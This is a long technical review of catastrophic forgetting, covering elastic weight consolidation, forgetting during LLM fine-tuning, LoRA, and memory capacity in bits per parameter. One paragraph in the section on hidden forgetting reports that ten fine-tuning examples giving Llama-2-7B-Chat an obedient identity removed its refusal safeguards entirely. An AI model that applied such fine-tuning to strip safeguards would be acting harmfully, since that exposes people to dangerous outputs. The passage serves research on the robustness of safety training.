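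Replay has a possible counterpart in the brain. In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) noted that damage to the hippocampal system disrupts recent memories but spares remote ones. They proposed that the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and then helps to bring them back, so that the neocortex can learn them gradually alongside older knowledge. French, and separately Ans and Rousset, used this plan to build pairs of networks that forgot gradually. In each pair, one network learned new material while the other kept the old, and the two exchanged pseudopatterns.

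The usual objection to replay is the storage it needs. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, accept that interleaving data from different tasks prevents forgetting, but call it impractical for large numbers of tasks because the amount of stored data grows in proportion to the number of tasks. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* also argues that replay cannot scale. These objections may be good reasons to look for another method, but they don't concern how much the network itself can hold.

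### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, wanted to protect task A without keeping its data. Their method, *elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), ties each weight to its old value with a kind of spring and makes the spring stiffer if the weight is important for A. During training on B, the network minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ∗_A,i)²

The symbols mean the following:

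- L(θ) is the total loss for the weights θ.
- L_B(θ) is the loss on task B alone.
- Σᵢ means that the last term is added up over all the weights, and i is the number of the weight.
- θᵢ is the present value of weight i, and θ∗_A,i is its value at the end of training on A.
- Fᵢ is the importance of weight i for task A.
- λ is a number that the researcher chooses. A higher λ favours the old task over the new one.

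Fᵢ comes from a quantity called the *Fisher information*. Near the end of training on A, it roughly measures how sharply A's loss curves upward as weight i moves away from its value. If the loss hardly rises, Fᵢ is close to 0 and the weight can move freely. Calculating Fᵢ for every weight takes little computation because it requires only the slopes that training already uses.

The formula comes from probability theory. Given the data for both tasks, Bayes' rule splits the log-probability of a set of weights into a part that depends on B's data and a part that summarises all the information about the weights in A's data. Calculating A's part exactly would preserve all of that information, but nobody can do this for a deep network. Kirkpatrick and colleagues therefore replaced it with a separate bell curve for each weight, centred on θ∗_A,i and narrower where Fᵢ is larger. The penalty in the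 formula comes from the logarithm of these curves.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each task used the same pictures but shuffled their pixels in a different fixed order, so the tasks were equally hard but needed different solutions. To compare training methods, they used a network with two hidden layers of 400 units. With ordinary gradient descent, error on the first task rose steeply as soon as training on the second began. When every weight was held equally strongly to its old value, the network kept much more of what it had learned on the first task but could not learn the second properly. With EWC, it learned the second task and could still do the first.

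Kirkpatrick and colleagues say that penalising changes to every weight equally failed because it left "little spare capacity" for learning task B. But elastic weight consolidation (EWC) succeeded with a network of the same size, so the network had enough capacity, and the equal penalties had kept training from using it. Someone who had seen only the result with equal penalties might well have concluded that the network was too small.

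They also measured how much pairs of tasks relied on the same weights. When the shuffle affected only a small square in the middle of the picture, the tasks shared weights throughout the network. When it affected nearly the whole picture, the tasks used largely separate weights in the early layers but still shared weights near the output, presumably because both tasks had the same ten possible answers.

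Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) confirmed the main result in a replication with the same title as the original, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They tested EWC on shuffled digits and on rotated ones. Networks trained with EWC forgot significantly less than those trained in the ordinary way, but learned new tasks slightly less efficiently.

### What EWC misses

EWC does not solve the two-weight example. After training on A, both weights are equally important, with F₁ = F₂ = 1. For λ = 1, EWC ends at (0.25, 0.5), where the outputs are 0.75 on task A and 0.25 on task B. For λ = 9, it ends at (0.45, 0.5), with outputs of 0.95 and 0.45. Whatever λ is, the two errors add up to 0.5, and the weights never reach (0, 1).

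This happens because Fᵢ measures the importance of each weight separately. Task A needs w₁ + w₂ to equal 1, so lowering w₁ does no harm if w₂ rises by the same amount, but the penalty still holds w₂ at 0.5. A fuller penalty, with a term for every pair of weights, would lead to (0, 1). EWC leaves out these terms because a network with a million weights has about half a trillion pairs.

*Spiking Neural Networks with Continual Learning for Steering Angle Regression* describes EWC as intended to find a common solution if the tasks have one and a compromise if they don't. The two-weight unit ends with a compromise even though a common solution exists, so a poor result with EWC is weak evidence that the network lacks the capacity to learn all the tasks.

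In a more ambitious experiment, Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a single network on ten Atari games in turn, returning to each game several times. For each run, they picked the games at random from 19 that a standard network could learn to play at human level. They scored each game from 0, for play no better than random, to 1, for human level or above, so the maximum total was 10. The total stayed below 1 with ordinary gradient descent. With EWC, the network learned to play several games, though its total remained below that of ten separate networks.

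The shortfall could result from making one network learn ten games. Ten separate networks also have roughly ten times as many weights as one network of the same size, although the shared network was about four times the standard size and had a few weights reserved for each game. Giving the network the identity of the current game helped only modestly, so difficulty identifying the game was not the main problem.

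Kirkpatrick and colleagues then tested how well EWC had estimated the importance of each weight. They took a network that had learned a single game and added noise to its weights only in ways that, according to the Fisher information, should not have affected its play. Its score fell as much as it did when they added noise to all the weights but made it smaller on the important ones. EWC had evidently underestimated the importance of some weights. The researchers consider this the method's main limitation, and the network may well have had the capacity to play all ten games better.

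### Separate weights for each task

Progressive networks prevent overwriting by giving each task its own weights. *Continual deep reinforcement learning with task-agnostic policy distillation* describes each task's block of weights as a *column*, which also has connections from the earlier columns so it can use what they learned. Training on a new task never changes the old columns, so performance on the old tasks stays the same.

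This supports the view that forgetting comes from changes to shared weights, but it cannot show whether the original network had run out of capacity, because every new column also adds capacity. Separate columns can also waste weights. For the two-weight unit, they would use four weights on a problem that two can solve.

Freezing weights without adding new ones keeps the network the same size, but it can stop the network from learning both tasks. If we freeze w₁ after task A, the unit cannot learn B. If we freeze w₂, the unit forgets A just as before, because training on B would not have changed w₂ anyway. The joint solution requires both weights to change, so freezing either one rules it out.

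### Where a protected network runs out of room

A network that resists overwriting must eventually run out of capacity. Kirkpatrick and colleagues measured this by training a linear network with 1,000 weights on random patterns, one after another, each with a random yes-or-no answer. Random patterns share no regularities, so each one uses some of the network's capacity. They counted a pattern as remembered if its signal was stronger than the noise from all the others.

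For the first few hundred patterns, elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and ordinary gradient descent performed almost equally. The signal-to-noise ratio for the first pattern fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of patterns learned, from about 10 after ten patterns to about 3 after a hundred. Near 1,000 patterns, old memories began to fade exponentially under gradient descent but continued to fade slowly under EWC, and the network trained with EWC retained a larger share of what it had learned.

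Once the network exceeded its capacity, EWC did worse than no protection at all. Each pattern adds to the importance EWC assigns to some weights, and nothing reduces it, so the weights become harder to change until none can move enough to store anything new. An unprotected network at least retains the most recent patterns, because it overwrites the old ones. Kirkpatrick and colleagues warn that EWC is also prone to a "blackout catastrophe", in which a full network can neither retrieve its old memories nor store new ones.

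A Hopfield network, an older design, stores patterns as stable states and settles into one when given part of it. According to *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity*, such a network can recall its patterns almost perfectly up to its limit, but storing a few more can cause a blackout, in which it can no longer recall any of them. Some writers also call this catastrophic forgetting, which can be confusing because the cause here is a shortage of room, and replaying the old patterns would not help.

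Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw no blackout with the digits or the Atari games. They think the networks were operating well below their capacity.

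## How much do today's large models forget when they are trained further?

Most specialised language models are fine-tuned general models. The usual method is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers token by token. The examples usually cover only the new domain, so the model learns its tasks in sequence, which is what made McCloskey and Cohen's network forget its sums. Large models forget too, but the measured losses range from almost nothing to more than 30 percentage points.

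*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports one of the largest losses. Fine-tuning lowered scores for general abilities, such as following instructions and understanding several languages, by an average of 33.2 points. In one example, the model's share of correct maths answers rose from 40.6% to 65.0%, but it failed to keep to the required format. The fine-tuned model may therefore be no more useful to someone who needs correct answers in a fixed format.

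*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports smaller and less even losses for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta. After fine-tuning on LIMO, a set of maths problems with worked solutions, the model did worse in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. Its score fell by 2.7% on average, with drops of 12% in engineering, 5.7% in physics and only 0.1% in business. It also fell by 0.9% in maths, so practice on one style of maths problem does not guarantee a better score on another. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 also lost most in engineering, with a drop of 9.8%.

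How much a model forgets also depends on the domain of the new training. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 73 million tokens of programming questions and answers. At its best the model solved about 50% of a set of programming problems, but its average on three tests of common sense and school science fell as low as 41.4%, where guessing would score about 33%. A separate copy of Llama 2 trained on 103 million tokens of maths still averaged 55.9% on the same three tests after 16 passes through the data. In both domains, longer training tended to cause more forgetting.

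### Does a larger model forget less?

In 2022 Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer found that larger pretrained networks forget less. According to *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), they suggested that larger networks represent different inputs in directions closer to right angles with each other, so a change made for one disturbs the others less. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) notes that other early work found no benefit from size in networks trained from scratch, and that longer training can remove the benefit. *The impact of model size on catastrophic forgetting in Online Continual Learning* (2024) cites a study of language models in which larger models forgot more. Larger models usually start with higher scores, so this result may only reflect that they had more to lose.

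The most systematic measurements come from Apple. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fine-tuned models of five sizes, from 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, on 12 kinds of text. They used between 300,000 and 30 million tokens of each kind and stopped where the model did best on new text from the target domain. As a measure of forgetting, they took the rise in the model's loss on the general text of its original training. When the fine-tuning data contain no general text, their formula is

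rise in loss = A × D^β / N^α + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, and A, α, β and E are constants fitted separately for each domain. For a collection of maths problems, A = 389, α = 0.74, β = 0.44 and E = 0.06. For fine-tuning on 30 million tokens of these problems, the formula gives a rise of 1.82 for the smallest model, which multiplies its perplexity on general text by about six. For the largest model, the rise is 0.20, which increases perplexity by about a fifth.

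Because α is larger than β, a bigger model should forget less even if its fine-tuning data grow in proportion. Multiplying model size and data by ten halves the first term of the formula. α was larger than β for maths and for nearly every other domain, if not all, though the experiments stopped at 30 million tokens.

*A Deafening Silence* (2026) tests much larger models and interprets a similar trend differently. In the Pythia family of open models, forgetting, measured as a rise in loss, fell from 3.1 at 160 million parameters to 0.10 at 12 billion. But the larger models had received far fewer fine-tuning tokens per parameter. They forgot more when they were trained for longer, so the paper describes their forgetting as deferred.

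The length of the original training also matters. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained models of different sizes until they had the same loss on English, then taught them Spanish. The larger models forgot less English. Among models of the same size, those with longer original training forgot more, presumably because they had less spare capacity. This is a problem for small commercial models, which developers often train for a very long time to make them cheap to run.

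Tests of particular abilities are less encouraging. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on chemistry questions. The larger models began with better general scores, but reaching high accuracy in chemistry substantially lowered those scores for all three models. *CapTrack* (2026) compared small, medium and large models across many abilities and found no consistent relation between size and forgetting, except that small models lost more on a few abilities, such as citing sources.

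These results may be compatible, because average loss over general text can barely change even when one skill gets much worse. For example, a model that stops following formatting instructions may still predict ordinary web pages very well. Larger size seems to protect average loss better than it protects any particular ability, but most of these experiments tested models with at most 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the trillion in a system such as Intern-S1-Pro.

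### Reinforcement learning and the distance from the original model

Fine-tuning can also use the model's own answers. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), a checker scores these answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Shenfeld and colleagues compared RL with SFT on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, using maths, chemistry and tool-use tasks. They trained dozens of models with different settings and tested each on its new task and on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge, common sense and programming. As the new skill improved, scores on the unrelated benchmarks hardly changed with RL but fell substantially with SFT. In maths, even a small gain from SFT came with a sharp loss on those benchmarks.

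The explanation that Shenfeld and colleagues propose rests on how far the model's answers move. They measure this with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, calculated only on questions from the new task:

KL = Σ π₀(y) × ln(π₀(y) / π(y))

The sum runs over the possible answers y. The original model gives each answer the probability π₀(y), and the fine-tuned model gives it π(y). If the two probabilities are equal for every answer, the divergence is 0.

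Suppose a network is shown a handwritten digit and must answer with any even digit if the one shown is even. For a picture of a 4, it starts with a probability of 18% for each of the five even digits and 2% for each odd one, so it is right 90% of the time. One way to reach 99% is to raise every even digit to 19.8% and lower every odd one to 0.2%, which gives a divergence of 0.14 from the starting probabilities. Another is to put 98.2% on the digit 0 and 0.2% on each of the others, which gives a divergence of 3.16.

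In a very similar experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues taught a small network to classify digits as even or odd and to recognise pictures of clothes, then trained it further on the digits alone. One set of SFT labels used 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one, which pulled the network towards a solution further from its original answers. RL accepted any digit of the right kind, so the network could stay close to its original answers, and it forgot less about clothes. Across all the runs, a curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the size of the changes to the weights accounted for 34% to 58%, depending on the measure used. In the language models, the figure for KL divergence was 71%.

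RL does well here because it reinforces answers that the model already gives fairly often. SFT can do equally well if its examples have the same property. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose the SFT labels to minimise the divergence, the model forgot even less than with RL. They do not know why a large shift on the new task damages old abilities, but mention limited capacity as one possibility.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes RL's advantage to training on the model's own answers. However, the model forgot severely when the researchers used SFT on answers collected once, from the original model, and much less when they collected new answers at the start of each pass. The original model's answers ought to be the closest of all, so closeness cannot be the whole explanation. Perhaps repeated training on one fixed sample pushes the model towards those exact answers.

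A more serious challenge is that SFT can cause less forgetting under different settings. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) revisited experiments in which SFT had caused severe forgetting, using a lower learning rate (the step size η) and smaller batches of examples. On a tool-use task, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 trained this way scored 1.03 points lower than under the settings that were best for the task alone, but kept 9.27 points more of its old abilities. The tool-use test has 97 questions, so the difference in task score is about one question. In another experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned as much from SFT as from RL, with essentially no loss elsewhere.

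This weakens the case that RL is necessary. It doesn't weaken the link with KL divergence, since smaller steps probably also keep the model closer to its original answers. Shenfeld and colleagues had tried several learning rates for SFT, so careless tuning may not explain all of the gap they found. Joshi and colleagues also found that a method that trains the model on its own answers is less sensitive to the settings than SFT. Whichever method they use, developers who check only the new task will tend to choose settings that cause more forgetting.

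### Changing fewer weights

*Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small addition to them. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by a table of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million. LoRA adds the product of two narrow tables:

W_new = W + γAB

W holds the frozen weights and γ is a fixed scaling factor. If A has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and B has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, training adjusts only 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as W contains. The width of 16 is the *rank* of the addition. A higher rank allows more varied changes but needs more memory.

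Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA usually learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot less. After 20 billion tokens of Python code, full fine-tuning solved 26.3% of the programming problems and scored 54.5% on the tests of common sense and science. LoRA at rank 256 solved 22.4% and scored 61.7%. When trained on programming questions and answers, LoRA at that rank solved as many problems as full fine-tuning and still forgot less. In maths, the difference in forgetting was tiny, and full fine-tuning balanced learning and forgetting slightly better.

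Later work mostly supports the finding that LoRA forgets less, with some exceptions. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) compared models that fitted the new task equally well and found that LoRA still forgot less, though at high learning rates it could forget more than full fine-tuning. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found that ordinary LoRA still caused a substantial drop in old abilities, and recovered about four points by adding a penalty similar to elastic weight consolidation. In a test by Marek and colleagues, a 205-million-parameter model trained with LoRA on 10 million tokens of maths text learned less and forgot more. This comparison may be unfair to LoRA, because they used one low learning rate for every method, while Biderman and colleagues searched for the best rate for each.

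The exceptions are less surprising given how LoRA changes a model. The product AB has 16.8 million entries and can alter every weight in the table, though only in a restricted pattern. This restriction limits the variety of changes but does not necessarily keep the model's answers close to the original ones.

### Erased or only hidden?

A low score after fine-tuning may mean that the model has lost some knowledge, or only that it no longer uses it. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested this by training a model on the birthdays, universities, employers and other details of 100,000 invented people and teaching it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new invented people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

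To find out whether the model still had the facts, the researchers retrained it on questions about half of the old material and tested it on the other half. The retraining did not include the test answers, so a model that had lost the facts would have scored close to zero. The model scored nearly 100% when they did this after the first 150 steps of training on the new people, and 96% when they did it at the end of that training. It had kept almost all of the facts but had stopped giving them in answer to the old questions.

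They also showed that very little training can restore a lost behaviour. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model trained to refuse harmful requests, refused every request in a test set. Fine-tuning on ten examples that gave it a new, completely obedient identity reduced its safety score from 100% to 0%. Another ten examples, in which it refused harmful requests, brought the score back to about 99%. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented people, because a model that refuses everything would also get a perfect score. But it suggests that a company could accidentally remove a model's safeguards with very little fine-tuning, and could perhaps restore them with almost as little.

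*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) explains how a fact can become hidden. If the people a network already knows all come from cities on one list, and the new people all come from cities on another, the network learns early in fine-tuning to favour the second list whenever a question asks for someone's hometown. It then gives the wrong city for the people it already knew, although it still ranks the right one above the others on the first list. As it learns the new people individually, this general preference becomes a hindrance and training partly reverses it. The old answers then come back, even though training includes no old examples. Meanwhile, changes specific to each new fact slowly do lasting damage to the old facts.

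Palit and colleagues found the same sequence when they fine-tuned OLMo 2, an open language model with one billion parameters, on invented people with randomly chosen employers and cities. The model lost facts it had learned earlier, recovered them and then slowly lost them again. When the training data instead covered real products and their manufacturers, the old facts did not return by themselves. The general preference stays useful in that case because the type of product helps predict the manufacturer.

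Palit and colleagues then removed the largest component of the change to each table of weights, which is the direction in which the table had changed most. This restored most of the old facts in both cases, but the model also lost some of the new ones. Removing a random component of the same size made no difference. Much of the knowledge that seemed lost was therefore only hidden, though the slower erosion was real. Both experiments tested facts, and it is less clear how much of a lost skill, such as programming, could be recovered this way.

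### What a specialist made from a generalist keeps

Forgetting may not matter to a company that needs only the new skill. An insurer's letter-sorting model can forget chemistry and still sort letters correctly. Forgetting matters more if the job also depends on general abilities, such as following a format or refusing dangerous requests, because the fine-tuning data may contain no examples of them.

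Mixing some general text into the fine-tuning data prevents most of the forgetting. In the formula of Bethune and colleagues, replacing a fraction p of the fine-tuning data with text from the original training reduces forgetting as much as enlarging the model from N to (1 + Bp)N parameters, where B is another constant for the domain. For maths problems B is 9,135, so 1% of general text protects the model as much as making it 92 times larger. The predicted rise in loss on general text falls from 1.82 to 0.12 for the smallest model and from 0.20 to 0.06 for the largest. For scientific papers, 1% is equivalent to making the model only about six times larger. The added text hardly affected the best loss in the target domain, and sometimes improved it when target data were scarce, though training took somewhat longer to reach it.

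Outside developers often lack a model's original training text, so Marek and colleagues had the model generate a substitute. They gave a version of Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters only the marker that opens a document, and it produced text such as articles, stories and code. They fine-tuned the model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, while penalising any change in its predictions on the generated text. The model learned Verilog and kept almost all of its accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge.

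The penalty worked equally well when the general text came from another developer's collection. But when Marek and colleagues trained the model to predict that text in the ordinary way, the model forgot more than it did without any general text, perhaps because it now had a second unfamiliar kind of text to learn.

Even the penalty failed when the model had no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues taught Spanish to two models with 6 million parameters each, using the penalty to protect their English. The model originally trained on 20 tokens per parameter improved in Spanish without getting worse at English. The one trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter got worse at English whenever it improved in Spanish, however strong the penalty was.

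## When must tasks trained together compete for room?

Joint training prevents overwriting, but it cannot help if no single set of weights solves every task. The smallest example is a network with one weight, w, whose output is w times its input. Task A requires the input 1 to give 1, so it needs w = 1. Task B requires the input 2 to give 0, so it needs w = 0. Training on both at once minimises

½(w − 1)² + ½(2w)²

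The slope of this loss is (w − 1) + 4w, which is zero at w = 0.2. The network then outputs 0.2 for task A, where the target is 1, and 0.4 for task B, where the target is 0. Any other value of w increases the error on at least one task. A specialist network with a single weight gets its own task exactly right.

Adding one parameter removes the conflict. If the output is wx + b, then w = −1 and b = 2 solve both tasks. The conflict would also disappear if task B required the input 2 to give 2, because w = 1 would then solve both tasks without b. Whether two tasks compete therefore depends on the size of the network and on what the tasks have in common.

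A network can run out of room in two ways. *Parameter capacity* is the total amount it can store in its weights. *Representation capacity* is how much information about one input can pass through a shared layer to the outputs. Storing a million people's birthdays takes a lot of parameter capacity but little representation capacity, since each answer is only one date. Reporting a hundred unrelated details of every photograph takes a lot of representation capacity, since the shared layer has to carry all hundred at once.

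Researchers measure both in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking out one of 300 equally likely universities takes log₂ 300 bits, or about 8.2.

### How many bits fit in a weight?

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used invented biographies to measure how much information a model's parameters can store. Each person had a random name, pronoun, birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer. Apart from the name, these details contain about 47.6 bits per person. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters on up to 10 million people, and varied the wording and order of the sentences each time a person appeared.

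They measured what a model had learned by subtracting its remaining uncertainty from the total information. If a model gives the right university a probability of ½, it is one bit short of certainty, so it has learned 7.2 of the 8.2 bits needed to identify the university.

When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the models that stored the most held slightly more than 2 bits per parameter, and none held more than 2.3. If the biographies contained no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, the model learned nearly all of them. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the maximum fell to about 1 bit. After enough training, the shape of the network made little difference. An ordinary network stored only 1.3 times as much per parameter as a mixture of experts with 32 sub-networks per layer, even though the mixture used less than 9% of its parameters on each token.

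A year later, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated capacity at about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on strings of 64 tokens, each picked at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each string carries 704 bits, or 11 per token, and has no pattern that a model could learn instead of memorising it. They measured memory as the number of bits saved by using the model to write down all the strings.

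With more strings, the saving rose and then levelled off, at about 25 million bits for a model with 6.86 million parameters. That is the content of some 36,000 strings. On average, models stored 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, so most of the extra precision went unused. These figures are lower bounds, because gradient descent may not find the weights that store the most.

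*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats the 3.6 as a refinement of the 2 and combines them into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. The two figures are better kept separate because they measure different things. Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts that a model learned from varied English sentences, and they checked that it could usually give those facts in answer to new questions. Part of the network has to handle the language, which adds nothing to the count. Morris and colleagues counted any reduction in the bits needed to encode the exact strings, whether or not the model could use them. They also trained for much longer. At their settings, the model sees each string in a set of 40,000 about 50,000 times.

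*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the method of Morris and colleagues but had small transformers memorise random labels, and found a much lower figure of about 0.8 bits per parameter. A figure for bits per parameter means little unless we also know the kind of data and the amount of training.

For a model with one billion parameters, the main results give these totals:

| What the model stores | Bits per parameter | Total | Roughly equal to |
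|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that came up 1,000 times | 2 | 2 billion bits (250 MB) | 40 million invented people |
| Facts that came up 100 times | 1 | 1 billion bits (125 MB) | 20 million invented people |
| Random strings | 3.6 | 3.6 billion bits (450 MB) | 5 million strings of 64 tokens |

The totals are extrapolations, especially the last, which comes from models at most a fiftieth of that size. But we can use them to estimate roughly when two tasks must compete. Suppose each task has 800 million bits of unrelated facts. A one-billion-parameter model could learn both, given enough repetition. If each task had 1.5 billion bits, the model could learn either one but not both.

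The number of bits in real tasks is harder to estimate. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that a model with 7 billion parameters could store more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. The estimates don't contradict each other, because they assume different collections and amounts of training, but neither is a reliable measure of how much of a given model's capacity is in use.

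### What happens when the weights are full?

A full network can divide its capacity unequally among its tasks. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) compares the division to packing a knapsack with the goods worth most per kilogram. Its theory assumes that a well-trained network uses each unit of capacity where it lowers the total loss most.

Suppose a network has room for 1,000 facts. Task A has 1,000 facts and accounts for 90% of the questions, while task B has another 1,000 facts and accounts for the other 10%. A stored fact from A answers nine times as many questions as one from B, so the loss is lowest if the network stores all of A and none of B. If the network grew to hold 1,500 facts, the extra 500 would all come from B. If B accounted for more than half the questions, B would displace A. A modest change in the size of the network or in the mixture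 of data can therefore determine whether it learns a task at all. By contrast, in the equal division of energy that Goldfeder and colleagues described, every added task takes a little from all the rest.

In real networks, adding data can reduce what a model learns even before it reaches its storage capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this by mixing their biographies with junk. One eighth of the training text described the people they wanted the model to learn about, and the rest described people from a pool of 100 million others, each of whom appeared very rarely. Each useful fact still appeared 100 times, but the model stored only one-twentieth as much of the useful information as it did without the junk.

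The junk mostly slowed down the learning and can't have taken up much room, because the model learned next to nothing about the people in it. When the useful facts came up 300 times, the model stored about a third as much as in the original test without junk, and at 1,000 times it stored only 1.3 times less. Junk that repeated the biographies of the same 1,000 people did no harm. Marking each useful biography with a special token reduced the loss from 20-fold to twofold, presumably because the model could then distinguish useful text from junk. A generalist may therefore do poorly on a rare subject because it needs more practice, in which case adding parameters would be the wrong remedy.

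A shortage of room can also help. Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with ordinary web text, which does have patterns. Models trained on a small collection memorised individual passages. Once the collection held more information than a model could store, the model memorised less of each passage and became better at predicting new text. One explanation they mention is that a model that can't store passages one by one has to use the same information for many of them.

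Large language models are trained on far more text than they can memorise. At 3.6 bits per parameter, Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 can store about 29 billion bits. Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about one bit for every 500 tokens. Such a model can only do well by finding patterns that its texts have in common. Tasks that share those patterns don't each need a separate copy of them, but facts with no common pattern do compete for room.

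### How wide should a shared layer be?

A network with plenty of weights can still have a layer that passes on too little information. Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, worked out when this happens in a simple linear network. It has k tasks, each of which predicts one number. A shared layer B turns the inputs x into r numbers, and each task i has its own output weights A_i:

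prediction for task i = x B A_i

Let θ_i be the weights that a specialist would use for task i. If r is at least k, the shared layer can output a separate number for each of the k tasks. Column i of B then holds θ_i, and A_i gives that column a weight of 1 and the others 0. Each task gets the same weights as its specialist, so the tasks don't interfere with each other.

When a layer is wide enough that tasks trained together don't compete for room, they don't help each other either. If a task has too few examples, a network trained on that task alone will overfit them, and the jointly trained network can do the same. A narrower layer makes the tasks share features, which may improve performance on a task with little data.

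A shared layer that is too narrow can make tasks compete, depending on how the tasks are related. If x₁ and x₂ are unrelated inputs that vary equally, task 1 is to report x₁ and task 2 is to report x₂, then a layer that can pass on only one number can't serve both perfectly. Passing on x₁ lets the network account for all the variation in task 1's target and none in task 2's. Passing on x₁ + x₂ lets it account for half the variation in each. The two shares add up to 100% for every other weighted sum too. But if task 2 were to report 3x₁ instead, passing on x₁ would serve both tasks perfectly.

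Wu and colleagues also tested six sentence-classification tasks with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text in order. They trained a separate network for each task and chose the best width for each, and these widths added up to 1,205. A single network for all six tasks did best with a shared width of only 100. Its average accuracy was 85.1%, against 82.6% for the separate networks.

The joint network did better on all four tasks that involve judging whether an opinion is positive or negative, but worse on the other two. Its accuracy fell from 91.5% to 89.5% at separating subjective from objective sentences, and from 85.7% to 78.7% at sorting questions by type. This is probably because the four opinion tasks need much the same information and the other two need different information. However, Wu and colleagues chose the layer's width by its average result, so a wider layer might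 have suited those two tasks better.

### Four answers and two bits

The linear example suggests that related tasks need less room in a shared layer. Khan (2026), in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, proved a general version for tasks that all have to be answered from the same layer:

Σ I(Z; Yₜ) ≤ C + TC

- Z is what the shared layer holds for a given input, and Yₜ is the correct answer, or label, for task t.
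- I(Z; Yₜ) is the number of bits that Z reveals about that answer. Σ adds these up over the tasks.
- C is the capacity of the layer, meaning the number of bits about the input that can pass through it.
- TC, the *total correlation*, is the redundancy among the answers. It is the sum of the bits in each answer separately, minus the bits in all the answers together.

Take four yes/no labels for a photograph, each equally likely to be yes or no, and a layer that can carry 2 bits. Counted separately, the labels always contain 4 bits. How many get through depends on how the labels are related:

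| The four labels | Bits in all four together | Redundancy | Upper limit (C + TC) | Bits that can get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 of 4 |
| Two identical pairs | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 of 4 |
| All identical | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 of 4 |

The two-bit layer could carry two of the four answers in full if the labels are independent, but the other two would have to be guessed. When the labels are identical, the layer needs only one of its two bits to carry all four answers.

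The proof takes only a few steps. The information that Z gives about each answer is the uncertainty in that answer before seeing Z minus the uncertainty afterwards. Adding this up over all the tasks gives

Σ I(Z; Yₜ) = I(Z; all answers) + TC − Δ

where Δ is the redundancy that remains among the answers once Z is known. The layer gets its information only from the input, so it can't reveal more about the answers than the C bits it carries. And Δ is never negative, so leaving it out can only make the right-hand side larger.

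A network may fall short of the limit. Suppose that labels 1 and 2 are independent and label 3 is whether they differ. The three labels have one bit of redundancy, so the limit for a one-bit layer is 2 bits. But if the layer carries label 1, it gives no information about label 2 or label 3 taken separately, so its information about the three labels adds up to only 1 bit.

The inequality implies that if each of T independent tasks needs b bits, the shared layer needs at least T × b bits. Fifty unrelated yes/no labels need 50 bits, so if the capacity stays at 2 bits, the layer can carry at most 0.04 bits per label on average. If a developer keeps adding unrelated tasks without widening the layer, performance on some of them must get worse, however good the training is.

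### Sharing an adapter

Khan tested these ideas by training LoRA additions, or *adapters*, for BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In one test, he used short texts from the GoEmotions collection and treated each of the twelve most common emotion labels as a separate yes/no task. He scored each task by how often the model ranked a text with the emotion above one without it, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

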